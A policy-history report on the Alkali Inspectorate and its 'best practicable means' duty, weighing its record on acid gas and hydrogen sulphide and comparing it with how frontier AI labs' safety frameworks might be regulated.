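# Lessons from the Alkali Inspectorate for Evolving Best-Practice Safety Duties on Frontier AI Labs

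## What was the Alkali Inspectorate, and why compare it with AI oversight?

The Alkali Inspectorate was Britain's national inspectorate for industrial air pollution from 1864 to 1987. It had several official names and six parent bodies, but its work stayed much the same. A small group of government chemists visited factories, measured flue emissions and pressed owners to reduce them. From the 1870s, its main legal tool was a duty on owners to use the "best practicable means" (BPM) to prevent emissions, as far as current technique, cost and local conditions allowed. Inspectors worked out what this required in talks with each industry, and they could raise the requirement without a new Act of Parliament. Artificial intelligence (AI) techniques also change faster than legislation, which is why this report compares the Inspectorate with the oversight of AI companies.

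### Soda, acid gas and the courts

The Inspectorate was created because of the soda industry. Manufacturers used soda (sodium carbonate, an alkali) to make soap, glass, paper and bleached cotton. British works produced it from common salt by the Leblanc process, a French invention of the 1790s. Workers first heated salt with sulphuric acid, which turned the salt into sodium sulphate and released hydrogen chloride gas. The trade called this muriatic acid gas, and in damp air it becomes hydrochloric acid. Workers then roasted the sodium sulphate with coal and limestone and washed the soda out of the resulting black mass with water, leaving a heap of sulphurous waste.

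By the 1850s, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*, British works were decomposing some 250,000 tons of salt a year and releasing about 115,000 tons of acid gas. The second figure is uncertain, because the first Alkali Inspector estimated that 1,000 tons a week were escaping just before regulation began, less than half as much, though he thought his estimate very moderate. Either quantity was enough to kill trees. The main centres were Lancashire, Tyneside and Glasgow, and neighbours had begun complaining by the early 1820s, according to the group's history of the waste, *Galligu*.

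English law gave those neighbours two remedies. In May 1862 the Earl of Derby, a former prime minister with estates in Lancashire, described the failings of both when he asked the House of Lords for an inquiry. His speech is recorded in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates.

A landowner could sue for damages, but had to prove which works had done the harm. That was feasible while the works stood far apart, but became nearly impossible once they clustered, as they did around St Helens in Lancashire. Tall chimneys also carried the gas further and made its source harder to trace. One manufacturer, Muspratt, built a chimney 131 yards high to placate his neighbours. He eventually pulled down the works under threat of a £17,000 claim, the only case Derby knew of in which a suit for damages had ended the nuisance. Derby also described a small farmer who had received £40 or £50 a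 year from the owner of the works that spoiled his land. When the works changed hands, the new owner refused to pay unless the farmer could prove whose gas had done the damage, because another works stood within fifty yards. Even landowners who won did poorly. Sir John Gerard, a large landowner, recovered £2,000 in 1846 but spent £900 doing so. The manufacturers paid the damages and carried on, because the trade was profitable enough to cover them.

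The other remedy was an indictment for public nuisance, a criminal prosecution that brought the victim no compensation. Derby gave the example of a case against Peter Spence, who made alum and ammonia near Manchester. The trial lasted three days, involved at least forty-eight witnesses and cost the two sides about £6,000 in total, but it did not stop the fumes. They stopped because somebody later noticed a clause in Spence's lease forbidding buildings of that kind.

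### The 1862 Committee and the 1863 Act

Derby got his inquiry, the Select Committee on Injury from Noxious Vapours. He had taken care not to sound like an enemy of industry, telling the Lords that half his own property lay in manufacturing districts and that he would propose nothing that held the trade back. The case for legislation rested on the fact that a remedy existed. William Gossage, an alkali maker, described to the Committee the tower he had invented in 1836. Hydrogen chloride gas rose through a packed column while water ran down it, and since water absorbs several hundred times its own volume of the gas, hardly any reached the top.

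Leading firms had already installed such equipment. H. A. Bruce, explaining the Bill to the Commons in June 1863, said others had not because the process was rather expensive and makers could sell only about a third of the acid it yielded. According to the same Hansard debate, the manufacturers had first tried to solve the problem themselves, but failed because they could not bring in every member of the trade. Derby had told the Lords that April, also in Hansard, that the association they had planned would have sent its own sub-inspectors round members' works every day. A careful firm in that position has a fair reason to want a law that binds its careless rivals too.

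Manufacturers also had less public-spirited reasons to support regulation. Hawes (1995), in *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890*, reports that several of them drafted controls with Derby before the Committee met, and that the trade agreed to the central requirement, condensing 95% of the gas. Then in January 1863 a county court awarded a farmer £11 against a copper smelter. The sum was small, but the judge held that a victim could recover the whole loss from any one polluter, even if fifty had contributed. Hawes argues that until a higher court overturned the ruling in 1865, the manufacturers had a strong interest in helping to write a statute, particularly as they had asked for one that would exempt them from all other nuisance law.

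The resulting Act was narrow. It covered only alkali works because, as Bruce explained, they had an undoubted remedy and other polluting trades did not. It required each works to condense at least 95% of its acid gas and left the method to the owner. Inspectors could enter by day or night but could not order a change in the process. In committee the Commons also accepted several amendments that the manufacturers wanted or that eased their position. Henry Hussey Vivian, an MP who owned copper smelters, moved that no penalty should apply unless the inspector first certified the facts in writing, and another member had the daily fine for a continuing offence struck out. Hansard reports that Derby complained in July, during the final exchanges, that one Commons amendment had almost robbed the measure of practical use. E. P. Bouverie thought the measure a novelty and asked for a time limit, and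 the Act did at first run for only five years. British inspectors had entered factories before to protect workers, but these were the first whose job was to protect other people's property from what the factory let out.

The Act took effect on 1 January 1864. The Board of Trade, which was in charge of it, appointed Robert Angus Smith as Inspector. Smith was a Scottish chemist who had trained under Justus von Liebig in Germany and then built a consulting practice in Manchester, and he had many friends in the heavy chemical industry. After a dispute with the Treasury, he got four sub-inspectors, one for each region of the country. He had been an expert witness for the defence in the Spence trial, which left him with a lasting dislike of courtrooms. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation* traces his method to that experience.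 He preferred to have inspectors advise manufacturers, almost as travelling consultants, and to keep prosecution in reserve.

### From 1874 to 1990

Parliament made the Act permanent in 1868 but found within a few years that the 95% rule was out of date. Letting 5% of the acid escape had seemed tolerable when there were few works. By 1874 there were 130 or 140, and Lord Walsingham told the Lords, according to Hansard, that even 1% might now do more harm than 5% had done before. Owners could also release a great deal of gas in a single hour and still meet the average over a day. The Alkali Act of 1874 therefore also limited the concentration of acid to one-fifth of a grain (about 13 milligrams) per cubic foot of escaping air.

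The same Act introduced BPM, requiring owners to use the best practicable means of preventing the discharge of every noxious gas other than the one with the known remedy. This duty was already in clause 5 of the 1874 Bill, though histories often attach it to the Act of 1881, which followed a Royal Commission on the subject. The phrase was older still, since Derby had cited it in 1862 from an existing nuisance statute. The 1881 Act added a power for the minister to extend the list of regulated processes and gases by order, without waiting for Parliament to hold another inquiry. The *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* then consolidated the legislation and remained the Inspectorate's basic statute for the rest of its existence.

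For sixty years the inspectors dealt only with the heavy chemical trades. Their remit widened in steps from the 1920s, according to *Board of Trade and successors*, The National Archives' catalogue entry for the Inspectorate's papers. The largest step was a 1958 order that added every major heavy industry emitting smoke, grit, dust or fumes, including power stations, gas works and steel works. Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative MP who wanted the big cities to keep control of their own chimneys, told the Commons that these works burned about 130 million of the 220 million tons of fuel the country used each year (Hansard, 1958). The Inspectorate was to have 19 inspectors to supervise them when the order took effect, and 28 a year later.

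In 1975 the government moved the Inspectorate into the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, ending the Chief Inspector's independence. The Inspectorate became the Industrial Air Pollution Inspectorate in 1983. According to a National Archives catalogue entry, it merged on 1 April 1987 with the inspectorates for radioactive substances, hazardous waste and water to form Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Pollution. The Environmental Protection Act 1990 replaced the old duty with one based on "best available techniques", and the 1906 Act was repealed in England and Wales in stages between 1994 and 1996.

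### Why set it beside AI

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety frameworks, documents in which a lab says which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and what safeguards each one triggers. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as filtering out misuse, securing the model against theft, or monitoring what it does in use. Anthropic published an early framework in 2023. The labs write these documents themselves and can rewrite them.

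Turning such promises into law raises the problem Parliament faced between 1863 and 1874. A statute might name a test that every model must pass, or apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Within a few years, every new model may pass the test, dangerous or not, and developers may get the same capability from far less computation. A duty to use the best practicable safeguards would not become outdated in the same way, because once one lab showed that a stronger safeguard worked at a bearable cost, an inspector could start to expect it of the others.

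No published work seems to make this comparison in any detail, so every step of it is an inference, and some of the steps are weak. An alkali inspector could measure the gas in a flue, and Gossage's tower for absorbing the acid gas had existed for almost thirty years before anyone had to use one. AI safety has no agreed measuring instrument of that kind and no equivalent of the tower. The gases first covered by the "best practicable means" (BPM) standard are a better match for AI than the acid gas, because many of them had no full remedy either. Smith thought manufacturers should do the best they could in the meantime and adopt the better solution when it came. Whether that worked is a historical question, and four tests bear on it.

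The plainest test is whether emissions fell because of the inspectors, and not because acid had found a market or the Leblanc process was in decline. The early evidence is mixed. Smith reported after a year that works were releasing 1.28% of their gas on average, but in 1874 a peer called the same Act practically a dead letter.

Another concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads its regulator to serve it instead of the public. Manufacturers helped to draft the Act, and the Inspector had friends among them, so it is reasonable to suspect capture from the start. These facts do not prove it, since a rule can suit the firms and still protect people living nearby.

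The information test starts from an information asymmetry, in which the regulated firm knows more than the regulator about its risks, costs and technical options. In 1863 Derby warned that alkali makers would soon learn when the inspector had left for another part of the district. But the makers did not always know their own emissions. In his first report, which Derby read to the Lords in 1865 and Hansard preserves, Smith wrote that some makers who thought themselves blameless were releasing several times the legal amount of gas. They had never measured it. Frontier labs may well be similarly unaware of some of their own models' risks, in which case an inspector who only collects what the firm already knows will miss them too.

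The remaining test is whether the required standard rose over time. Going beyond the 95% rule took a new Act. BPM let inspectors ask for more as technique improved, and the case for copying it depends on how often they did so when firms would have preferred no change.

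## How did the best-practicable-means duty work?

The best-practicable-means (BPM) duty dates from the Alkali Act of 1874. Hansard shows that the Lords agreed to the clause containing it on 2 July that year, and Wikiwand's *Alkali Act 1863* gives 1 March 1875 as the day the Act took effect. At first the duty applied only to alkali works. The 1881 Act extended it to other trades, such as chemical manure, which may be why some histories date the duty from that Act.

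For most of the twentieth century, inspectors used the wording of the *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906*. The owner of an alkali works, or of any of 21 other listed kinds of works, had to use "the best practicable means for preventing the escape of noxious or offensive gases" and had to make any gas that still escaped "harmless and inoffensive". Under section 27, "means" covered the equipment, its maintenance, "the manner in which such appliances are used" and "proper supervision" by the owner. An owner with an excellent absorbing tower could therefore break the law by letting the water run dry.

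Williams (1977), in *Government Regulation of the Occupational and General Environments in the United Kingdom*, counts only four fixed emission limits in the 1906 Act. For everything else, owners had only the BPM duty. The Act's list of gases included chlorine, hydrogen sulphide, and fumes containing lead or arsenic, but not sulphur dioxide from burning coal.

Under a proviso to the duty, an inspector could not object to the concentration of muriatic acid gas leaving a chimney if it stayed within one-fifth of a grain per cubic foot, even though this was the gas that had led Parliament to create the Inspectorate. Makers of sulphuric acid had similar protection for one of their processes. Inspectors could freely demand lower concentrations as technique improved only for gases without such a limit.

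### What the fixed limits missed

A worked example shows why Parliament wanted a duty as well as numbers. In the first step of the Leblanc process, each unit of salt gave off one molecule of hydrogen chloride:

2NaCl + H₂SO₄ → Na₂SO₄ + 2HCl

By weight, 58.4 parts of salt yield 36.5 parts of gas, so 100 tonnes of salt yield about 62 tonnes of gas. The table shows how much of that escaped at four levels of control. The first two levels come from an 1868 speech recorded in Hansard, in which a minister told the Commons that some works had lost half their gas before the 1863 Act and that manufacturers had doubted they could get the loss below 10%. The last is the average that Smith reported after his first year. The right-hand column shows how much air a works would need to mix with the escaping gas to dilute it to 0.46 grams per cubic metre, the metric equivalent of the one-fifth of a grain per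 cubic foot in the amended 1906 Act.

| Share of gas escaping | Gas released per 100 tonnes of salt | Air needed to reach 0.46 g per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (some works before 1863) | 31 tonnes | 68 million cubic metres |
| 10% (the best some makers expected) | 6.2 tonnes | 14 million cubic metres |
| 5% (the legal maximum) | 3.1 tonnes | 6.8 million cubic metres |
| 1.28% (Smith's average) | 0.8 tonnes | 1.7 million cubic metres |

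The 95% rule limited the share of gas that escaped but put no limit on the total. A works that decomposed 100 tonnes of salt could release 3.1 tonnes of gas, and if it doubled the salt, it could release 6.2 tonnes and still comply. If every British works had met the rule exactly in the 1850s, when the trade used about 250,000 tons of salt a year, some 7,800 tons of gas would still have escaped each year.

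The concentration limit caught short, strong releases that a daily average hid, but a works could meet it by diluting its gas with air. A works that condensed only 90% of its gas could reach the same concentration as one that condensed 95% by drawing twice as much air through its chimney. Alkali works could not rely on dilution, because the law also required them to condense a set percentage of their gas. (The Environmental Chemistry Group describes the concentration limit as a replacement for the percentage, but the 1906 Act contains both.) A separate class of muriatic acid works had only the concentration limit, so no numerical rule stopped them from diluting. The drafters evidently understood the problem, because they applied the limit for sulphuric acid works to the gases "before admixture with air, smoke, or other gases".

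The BPM duty let an inspector look at how a works was run as well as what came out of the chimney. He could ask whether the tower was large enough, whether anyone was watching it, and whether gas was leaking from the furnace before it reached the flue. The proviso on muriatic acid ruled out only objections based on the amount of acid per cubic foot. On a plain reading, an inspector could still object to a badly run plant, or to an owner who diluted the gas with extra air to pass the test.

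BPM did not cap total emissions either. Two works using the best practicable means released about twice as much as one. The inspectors could offset growth only by tightening the standard or by asking for more in crowded districts.

### From registration to an agreed limit

An owner needed a certificate of registration to run a listed process lawfully, and had to renew it each year for £5 for an alkali works or £3 for any other works. The register seems to have held little more than names, addresses and the nature of the work, judging by vLex's *Alkali, &c. Works (Registration) Order, 1957* (1957). By 1972, according to Williams, the system covered 2,170 plants.

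The Inspectorate had the most power over a works at its first registration, when the design was cheapest to change and a refusal would keep the plant from opening. A new works, or one that had been closed for a year, could get a certificate only if it already had the appliances that the chief inspector thought it needed to comply. The owner could appeal to the Local Government Board, the ministry then in charge. The Inspectorate had less power over works that were already running when Parliament listed their process, because the Board could excuse them from the appliance requirement.

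Cement works and metal smelters came under the duty through a slower process. An inspector first investigated whether they could prevent their emissions "at a reasonable expense". If so, the Board could order them to use the best practicable means, and Parliament then had to confirm the order. According to Pontin's *Nuisance Law, Regulation, and the Invention of Prototypical Pollution Abatement Technology*, Smith had asked only for the power to inspect cement works, because no best practicable means yet existed for them. He hoped inspection would help produce one.

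Anyone designing a new plant needed to know what the chief inspector would accept. The Inspectorate settled this one industry at a time, in talks with the plant's management and any research association the firm belonged to. Williams notes that no independent body took part on the public's behalf. The firms also had no legal duty to develop better controls, so the inspectors had to coax them into spending money on research. By the 1970s the inspectors no longer did research, but made suggestions and monitored industry's work, as Pontin reports from a Royal Commission of the time.

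The talks usually produced a presumptive limit, an emission figure for a whole class of plant. A minister explained in Hansard's *Alkali Inspectorate* that most industries had general standards that applied at every site, while a minority of works had their own limits. The Chief Inspector published the general standards in his annual reports, but not the details of each case.

Meeting the presumptive limit normally counted as proof that a works was using the best practicable means. An owner whose works exceeded the limit was not automatically in breach, because the offence was failing to use the best practicable means and exceeding the limit was only evidence of that failure. Williams says that inspectors sometimes accepted a works that exceeded its limit. Since the limit had no legal force of its own, the Chief Inspector could change it whenever he judged that technique had improved.

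### When a works fell short

Inspectors could arrive without warning and run their own tests, as long as they did not interrupt production. The chief inspector could also demand a plan of the relevant plant, which the law required him to keep secret. In 1973 inspectors made about 14,000 visits, including about 300 to unregistered works where a local council wanted advice. The Inspectorate had 42 members at the end of 1974.

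An inspector who found a fault normally began with advice. If that failed, or the breach was serious, he could send an infraction letter, a formal written notice that the works had broken its duty. Williams puts the number of these letters at between 25 and 60 a year from 1970 to 1974, when there were fewer than ten prosecutions a year. George Sclater-Booth, the minister in charge, had argued in 1879 that few prosecutions did not mean poor inspection. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that inspectors did much good without going to court.

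Under the 1906 Act, only the chief inspector, or another inspector whom the Board chose for the case, could bring an action. He needed the central authority's consent and usually had three months from the offence. He also had to give the owner written notice at least 21 days before the hearing, naming "the means which such owner has failed to use" and the means that would be enough. According to Hansard, the notice period in the 1881 Bill was ten days until MPs lengthened it.

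The notice put a considerable burden on the inspector, who had to know of a remedy, describe it and persuade a county court that the owner should have used it. Showing that a works was poisoning its neighbours' trees was not enough. If nobody knew how to stop a gas, no one could be punished under the best-practicable-means duty for releasing it.

The penalties were small, and breaking the BPM duty cost less than breaking a fixed limit. A first failure to use BPM carried a fine of up to £20, and a later one up to £50 plus £5 a day. Exceeding a fixed limit cost up to £50 the first time and £100 after that. HackerNoon's *Alkali Manufactories*, a reprint of an article from the period, describes two cases from 1888 that fit this scale. Thomas Farmer & Co. paid £20 for failing to use BPM at a manure plant, and Joseph Fison & Co. paid £50 for letting too much acid gas escape from a sulphuric acid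 plant.

A certificate of compliance may have been a better incentive than the fines. At common law a victim who sued had to show which works had done the damage. The 1881 Bill let a neighbour sue any of several works that had contributed to a nuisance and recover from each in proportion to its share, even if that works' gas would have done no harm alone. MPs then accepted an amendment that protected any owner with a certificate from the chief inspector showing that his works had complied with the Act when the nuisance arose. J. G. Dodson, the minister, said that such a manufacturer could come to court with "a certificate of character". An owner who satisfied the inspector could therefore avoid these claims as well as a £20 fine.

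Neighbours had little control over enforcement. In 1874 the Earl of Ravensworth proposed that a justified complaint should oblige the Inspectorate to prosecute. Hansard records Lord Walsingham's reply that the Board should not be subject to "the dictation of private individuals", and Ravensworth withdrew the clause. Under the 1906 Act, a local sanitary authority could complain on information from ten residents, and the central authority had to investigate, but it still decided whether to prosecute.

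### Cost, technique and place

The 1906 Act explained what "means" covered but did not define "practicable". According to Williams, the inspectors turned to the definition in the Clean Air Act 1956, although its provisions did not apply to them. Under that definition, they weighed cost, the current state of technique and local conditions.

Technique set the outer limit, since an owner could not use a method that nobody had made to work. Cost then narrowed the choice, so inspectors trained as chemists had to judge how much an industry could afford. Local conditions should have led to stricter limits where many works stood close together or the surroundings were unusually vulnerable. Ministers told Parliament that inspectors always took these into account, but Williams found that local conditions had little influence in practice. A single emission limit normally applied to each class of plant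 wherever it stood, and only the required chimney height varied, according to the size of the plant.

They also took the two halves of the statutory duty in order. A works first had to do what was practicable to prevent the emission, and only then did they consider dispersing the remainder through a tall chimney. The order mattered because a chimney was often much cheaper than prevention, but it only thinned out the gas at ground level and did not reduce the amount released. In the 1920s, a farmer named Arthur Farnworth sued Manchester Corporation over fumes from its Barton power station, which was not then under the Inspectorate. Pontin writes that the corporation tested equipment that removed sulphur from the flue gas, but decided that buying off the farmer and building taller chimneys would cost less. Under the statutory duty, dispersal became the best practicable means only if prevention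 cost too much to be practicable.

Once a plant had met the Inspectorate's requirements, its owner could expect to run it for its full economic life, provided he maintained it. When the inspectors tightened a limit, existing plants generally kept to the old one until their control equipment needed replacing. The inspectors also gave industry a long time to comply with a new standard, sometimes longer than it had asked for.

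There is a reasonable argument for letting existing plants keep to the old limit until their equipment wears out. A firm that expects the rules to change every few years will put off buying equipment, while one that knows its investment is safe may agree to better equipment at the start. But this arrangement delayed improvements. If control equipment lasts twenty years and a trade's plants are spread evenly across all ages, half the plants will still be working to the old limit ten years after the inspectors tighten it. The published limit would then describe only the newer plants, and people living near an old works might wait two decades to benefit from it.

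### Who decided what was practicable

Legally, the court decided whether an owner had used the best practicable means, but in practice the Inspectorate did. Pontin goes a little too far in saying that neither the Alkali Acts nor the courts ever defined the term, so that it meant what the inspectors took it to mean. Section 27 defined part of it, and Thomas Farmer & Co. was fined under the duty. Ministers also kept out of the matter. When an MP asked in 1972 what guidance the government had given on the phrase, the minister answered "None" (Hansard, 1972). The Chief Inspector instructed his own staff in the light of section 27 and legal advice, and it was not customary to publish such instructions.

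Smith and Alfred Fletcher, his successor as Chief Inspector, saw this freedom as the whole advantage of the system. They called BPM "an elastic band" that inspectors could keep tight as knowledge improved. Fletcher also believed that a fixed limit discouraged manufacturers from doing better than it required. In the twentieth century, supporters added practical arguments. Williams points out that a rigid national limit will be too strict for some places and too lax for others, and that people may come to treat it as a safe level. If the limit proves unaffordable, the regulator has to weaken it in public and loses authority. The Chief Inspector argued in 1969 that other countries had much stricter limits on paper but rarely met them. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing advisory body, endorsed the BPM principle in its fifth report, and the government welcomed that support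 in its reply (Hansard, 1982). A peer told the Lords that the commission even wanted to extend the principle to waste going into water and onto land (Hansard, 1983).

The duty's flexibility could also let manufacturers delay, as in a case from St Helens that Hawes describes. Drainage from alkali waste was giving off hydrogen sulphide across the town, and by 1871 a Glasgow chemist had patented a process for treating it. In October 1882 Smith wrote to the soda makers that they should combine to recover the sulphur and that the matter was urgent. He received no acceptable answer and concluded that the makers "must either be legally compelled to act, or allowed more time", but he was already ill and died before he could force the choice. Fletcher took a gentler line. The makers gained years even though the inspectors could point to a remedy.

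The same phrase did worse in Britain's smoke-control laws from the 1840s to 1926, where History & Policy (2017) counts an ambiguous "best practicable means" (BPM) clause among the fundamental flaws. The phrase could serve a different purpose there. Under the Public Health Acts, for instance, a polluter whom a local council took to a lower court could plead BPM as a defence. Under the Alkali Acts, BPM was the owner's duty, and a specialist inspector decided whether a new plant met it before the plant could open. The comparison suggests that much of the duty's strength came from the inspectors and their power of prior approval, and rather little from its wording.

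Much therefore depends on the inspectors. Williams warns that BPM can look like "a convenient disguise for collusion" between the regulator and the regulated. Social Audit, a campaigning research group, complained in 1974 that people with technical expertise were making economic and political decisions. Outsiders were badly placed to check these decisions. Foul air around a works could mean that the agreed standard was too weak, or that it was sound but badly enforced, and Williams thought it could be hard to tell which. He wanted the authority to justify every element of BPM in public and review it regularly.

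Williams also thought BPM "quite unsuitable" where a failure could be catastrophic, and gave major radiation accidents as his example. The duty depends on a regulator being able to accept an imperfect remedy now and ask for a better one later, which is tolerable when waiting means damaged crops and bad air. Frontier labs' safety frameworks deal largely with more severe harms, so this objection is more serious for AI than for most of the works the Inspectorate supervised.

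## Did it cut pollution?

Within a year of starting work, the inspectors had cut the escape of acid gas by more than 90%. Over the next twenty-five years they largely failed to control hydrogen sulphide, which stank for miles around the Lancashire soda towns. In the twentieth century ministers credited the inspectors with large falls in industrial dust, based on figures that outsiders could not check. The BPM duty can account for only part of this record, because it was introduced ten years after the first inspections.

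### Acid gas from 1864 to 1888

The fullest early figures are in Smith's first report, which Lord Derby read to the Lords in May 1865, according to Hansard. Alkali works were then decomposing 5,762 tons of salt a week, which produced 3,325 tons of hydrogen chloride. Smith estimated that 1,000 tons a week had escaped before the Act, equal to 30% of that output. Practical inspection began in March 1864. By the following February, every works met the 95% rule, and 1.28% of the gas, about 43 tons a week, still escaped. Just over half of the 64 works on his list lost 0.1% or less of their gas, and five lost 4%.

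Derby overstated the fall when he told the Lords that the weekly escape of acid gas had dropped from 4,000 tons to 43. The 4,000 tons was the weight of liquid acid that the gas would have made, while the 43 tons was dry gas. Measured as dry gas in both cases, the escape fell from 1,000 tons to 43, or about 96%.

Smith's starting figure is less reliable than his final one. Hardly anyone had measured the gas before the inspectors arrived, and a high starting figure would make Smith's first year as inspector look more successful. His early tests offer a rough check. For some time after inspection began, a few works were still losing 40% of their gas, and a loss of 16% was very common. If 16% had been the average before the Act, the works would have released about 530 tons a week, and the cut would still have been 92%.

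The 1.28% may be too low. Each inspector covered many works and visited each only occasionally, so gas that an owner released between visits did not raise the average. The Environmental Chemistry Group explains that Fletcher later built a sampler that drew gas from the flue over several days, and that the inspectors sealed it to prevent tampering. Even careful owners missed short lapses. A Mr Balmain of St Helens passed the gas leaving his condenser through silver nitrate, the standard test for the acid, and then under a glass shade where he kept flowers. The flowers stayed healthy for a fortnight, then died within two hours after a brief fault that no other method had detected.

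The table compares Smith's weekly figures, converted to yearly totals, with the Environmental Chemistry Group's estimate for the 1850s and some 1888 figures from the trade article that HackerNoon reprints. All weights are in tons a year.

| Period | Salt decomposed | Gas produced | Share escaping | Gas escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 250,000 | about 150,000 | about 75% | 115,000 |
| Just before the Act | 300,000 | 173,000 | 30% | 52,000 |
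| Early 1865 | 300,000 | 173,000 | 1.28% | 2,200 |
| 1888 | nearly 600,000 | 380,000 | 1.96% | 7,600 |

Between 1865 and 1888 the amount of gas escaping more than tripled. The Leblanc trade was using twice as much salt and losing a larger share of the gas, though the average loss was still well inside the legal 5%. Part of the rise in the share may come from better sampling. The trade article also describes the 1888 figures as much lower than those of earlier years, so the average had probably been higher at some point in the 1880s. But if the trade had still been losing 30% of its gas, as Smith thought it did before the Act, it would have released 114,000 tons in 1888 instead of 7,600.

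Many people who lived near the works were unimpressed, because they judged by the state of their air. In March 1876 the Duke of Northumberland brought the Lords a petition from Tyneside about fumes from chemical, lead and gas works, and noted that employment in the alkali trade had risen by 35% at the last census. He still defended the inspectors, saying they were overworked but had "greatly diminished the cause of complaint" (Hansard). The 95% rule applied to only one part of the mixture his petitioners were breathing.

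### What else brought the acid gas down

Pontin argues that lawsuits had spread the use of Gossage's 1836 tower before the inspectors began work. In his account, alkali makers knew they could not run their works lawfully without a device of this kind, and where neighbours sued they had to clean up or close. He writes that by 1860 many works, perhaps most, condensed their gas without any regulator telling them to.

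Smith's numbers partly support Pontin. If 1,000 tons escaped out of 3,325, the works were already catching 70% of their gas before the Act. The estimate for the 1850s is that three-quarters escaped, which would put much of the improvement in the years just before 1863, but two rough estimates by different people are weak evidence of a trend. Pontin's emphasis on the courts is harder to reconcile with Derby's speech of 1862, which named only one suit for damages that had ended a nuisance.

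Smith also reported that thorough condensation was "known to very few" before the Act. That need not contradict Pontin, since a works could own a tower and still lose 16% of its gas through it. The inspectors probably added measurement and pressure to run the towers properly. The best reason for crediting them is that emissions fell within eleven months. The tower had been on sale for 28 years by then, and neither the price of acid nor the law of nuisance changed enough in 1864 to explain such a quick fall.

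The closest alternative explanation is the legal scare that followed the farmer's victory over a copper smelter in January 1863. If fear of such suits had been the main cause, owners could have relaxed once the ruling fell in 1865, but the 1888 average suggests they did not do so by much.

By 1888, however, makers had another motive. They could turn hydrochloric acid into chlorine and then into bleaching powder, which they sold to the textile and paper trades. Smith saw the beginnings of this, and noted that some works badly wanted the acid they had been throwing away. One large owner told him that he had paid £150 a year in damages for four years, while the alterations that brought him within the Act cost £300. Smith thought many works were in the same position, but this was the only such letter he had received. In the 1860s makers could still sell only about a third of their acid, so the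 market does not explain the first fall in the escape of acid gas, though it largely explains why the escape stayed low. By 1888 Leblanc makers were selling their soda at a loss and depended entirely on chlorine products to stay in business, and the gas that still escaped would have made nearly £150,000 worth of bleaching powder.

The Solvay process, a newer way of making soda from salt and ammonia, gave off no hydrogen chloride. In 1888 it used just over 200,000 tons of salt. If Leblanc works had processed that salt and lost 1.96% of the gas, about 2,500 more tons would have escaped, so by then the new process had reduced acid gas only modestly. It had a much larger effect on the waste heaps and on the survival of the Leblanc trade.

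Copper smelting, which the Alkali Acts did not then cover, offers a rough comparison. In the 1876 debate one peer said that the smelters around Swansea had found uses for their vapours and that the damage had gradually disappeared. Pontin traces the improvement there to complaints in about 1810 against John Henry Vivian, who hired the scientists Michael Faraday and Richard Phillips to design a treatment for his flue gas. The peer probably overstated the improvement. According to the Environmental Chemistry Group, the copper works of Swansea and St Helens were regular polluters, and their smoke carried arsenic and lead as well as sulphur dioxide. Private suits could start a clean-up without an inspector, but the copper trade shows no improvement as fast as that of the alkali works in 1864.

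### St Helens

Most histories of the early Inspectorate draw on its own annual reports. Hawes used the council minutes, medical reports and newspapers of St Helens, and came to a less favourable view of the Inspectorate.

St Helens had made alkali since 1829, and by the early 1860s it had sixteen chemical works, six copper works and thirteen glass factories. The manufacturers were the town's main employers and also ran it, and one of them was mayor for the borough's first five years. Fletcher, then the sub-inspector for the western district, was strict with them at first, and the first two prosecutions for missing the 95% rule were both against St Helens firms. The escape of hydrochloric acid gas eventually came under control.

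Owners who condensed the gas then had acid to get rid of. They made some of it into bleaching powder and poured much of the rest into the Sankey Brook, which ran past thousands of tons of alkali waste. Fresh waste was mainly calcium sulphide, as the Environmental Chemistry Group describes, and acid turns that into hydrogen sulphide, the gas that smells of rotten eggs:

CaS + 2HCl → CaCl₂ + H₂S

By Smith's figures, the Act made works across the country condense about 960 more tons of acid gas a week. Every 73 tons of acid can release 34 tons of hydrogen sulphide from the waste, so tipping all of it there could have released up to 450 tons a week. The true amount was surely much smaller, since makers used some of the acid and some never met any waste. Still, people could smell the brook up to eight miles away, and Hawes concludes that the rule on acid gas helped make the problem worse.

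The council had already tried to deal with it. In 1869 a railway company that drew canal water from the brook got Parliament to require the council to clean the brook within two years, but nothing improved. In 1873 Robert McNicoll, the town's first Medical Officer of Health, reported on the gas. He doubted that it raised the death rate but thought it made people, especially infants, ill much more often. That June the council gave the firms what Hawes calls "a licence to do nothing": it asked them to stop dumping acid, on the understanding that the ban would start once they had found an arrangement that suited them.

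The BPM duty arrived the next year and changed little. In 1876 the Local Government Board wrote to the council that the gas could now be reduced. The council asked the makers to adopt James Mactear's Glasgow process for treating the drainage from the heaps, but they ignored the request. In January 1877, while a Royal Commission was investigating noxious vapours, the makers agreed to stop draining acid into the brook and said they were willing to be compelled to do so. David Gamble, the leading local maker, told the commissioners that this was easy because the firms were making more bleaching powder, so few of them had any acid left to pour away.

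The agreement lasted as long as the bleaching powder boom. Prices fell, Solvay soda took customers, and in the winter of 1878–79 three of the town's oldest firms went bankrupt. By 1880 the borough's own tests showed that the acid in the brook had returned to its former level. A slump can reduce pollution by closing works, but this one also took away the market for the acid and made councillors reluctant to press firms that might fail. One councillor warned against "a mania against deleterious substances".

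From 1881 it was an offence to let acid and alkali waste mix. A resident inspector, whom the council had lobbied for, supervised the laying of the heaps, and by 1885 McNicoll reported that the only acid escapes he knew of were accidental. Recovering the sulphur would have dealt with the waste itself, but that took longer. In 1890 only two St Helens makers were using Alexander Chance's recovery process, and neither found its furnaces easy to run. Fletcher proposed that year to make treatment compulsory. The United Alkali Company, a new merger of the Leblanc firms, then promised to start treating all its new waste within six months. Tens of thousands of tons of old waste lay untouched until the twentieth century.

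How far the makers were stalling depends on whether Mactear's process worked. Smith recommended it, but the Environmental Chemistry Group says it failed on a large scale, as did earlier attempts by Gossage and Ludwig Mond, and dates the first success to the Claus-Chance process of 1881. If that is right, the firms had fair technical grounds for refusing it in the 1870s, and the delay that counts against the inspectors was closer to ten years than twenty.

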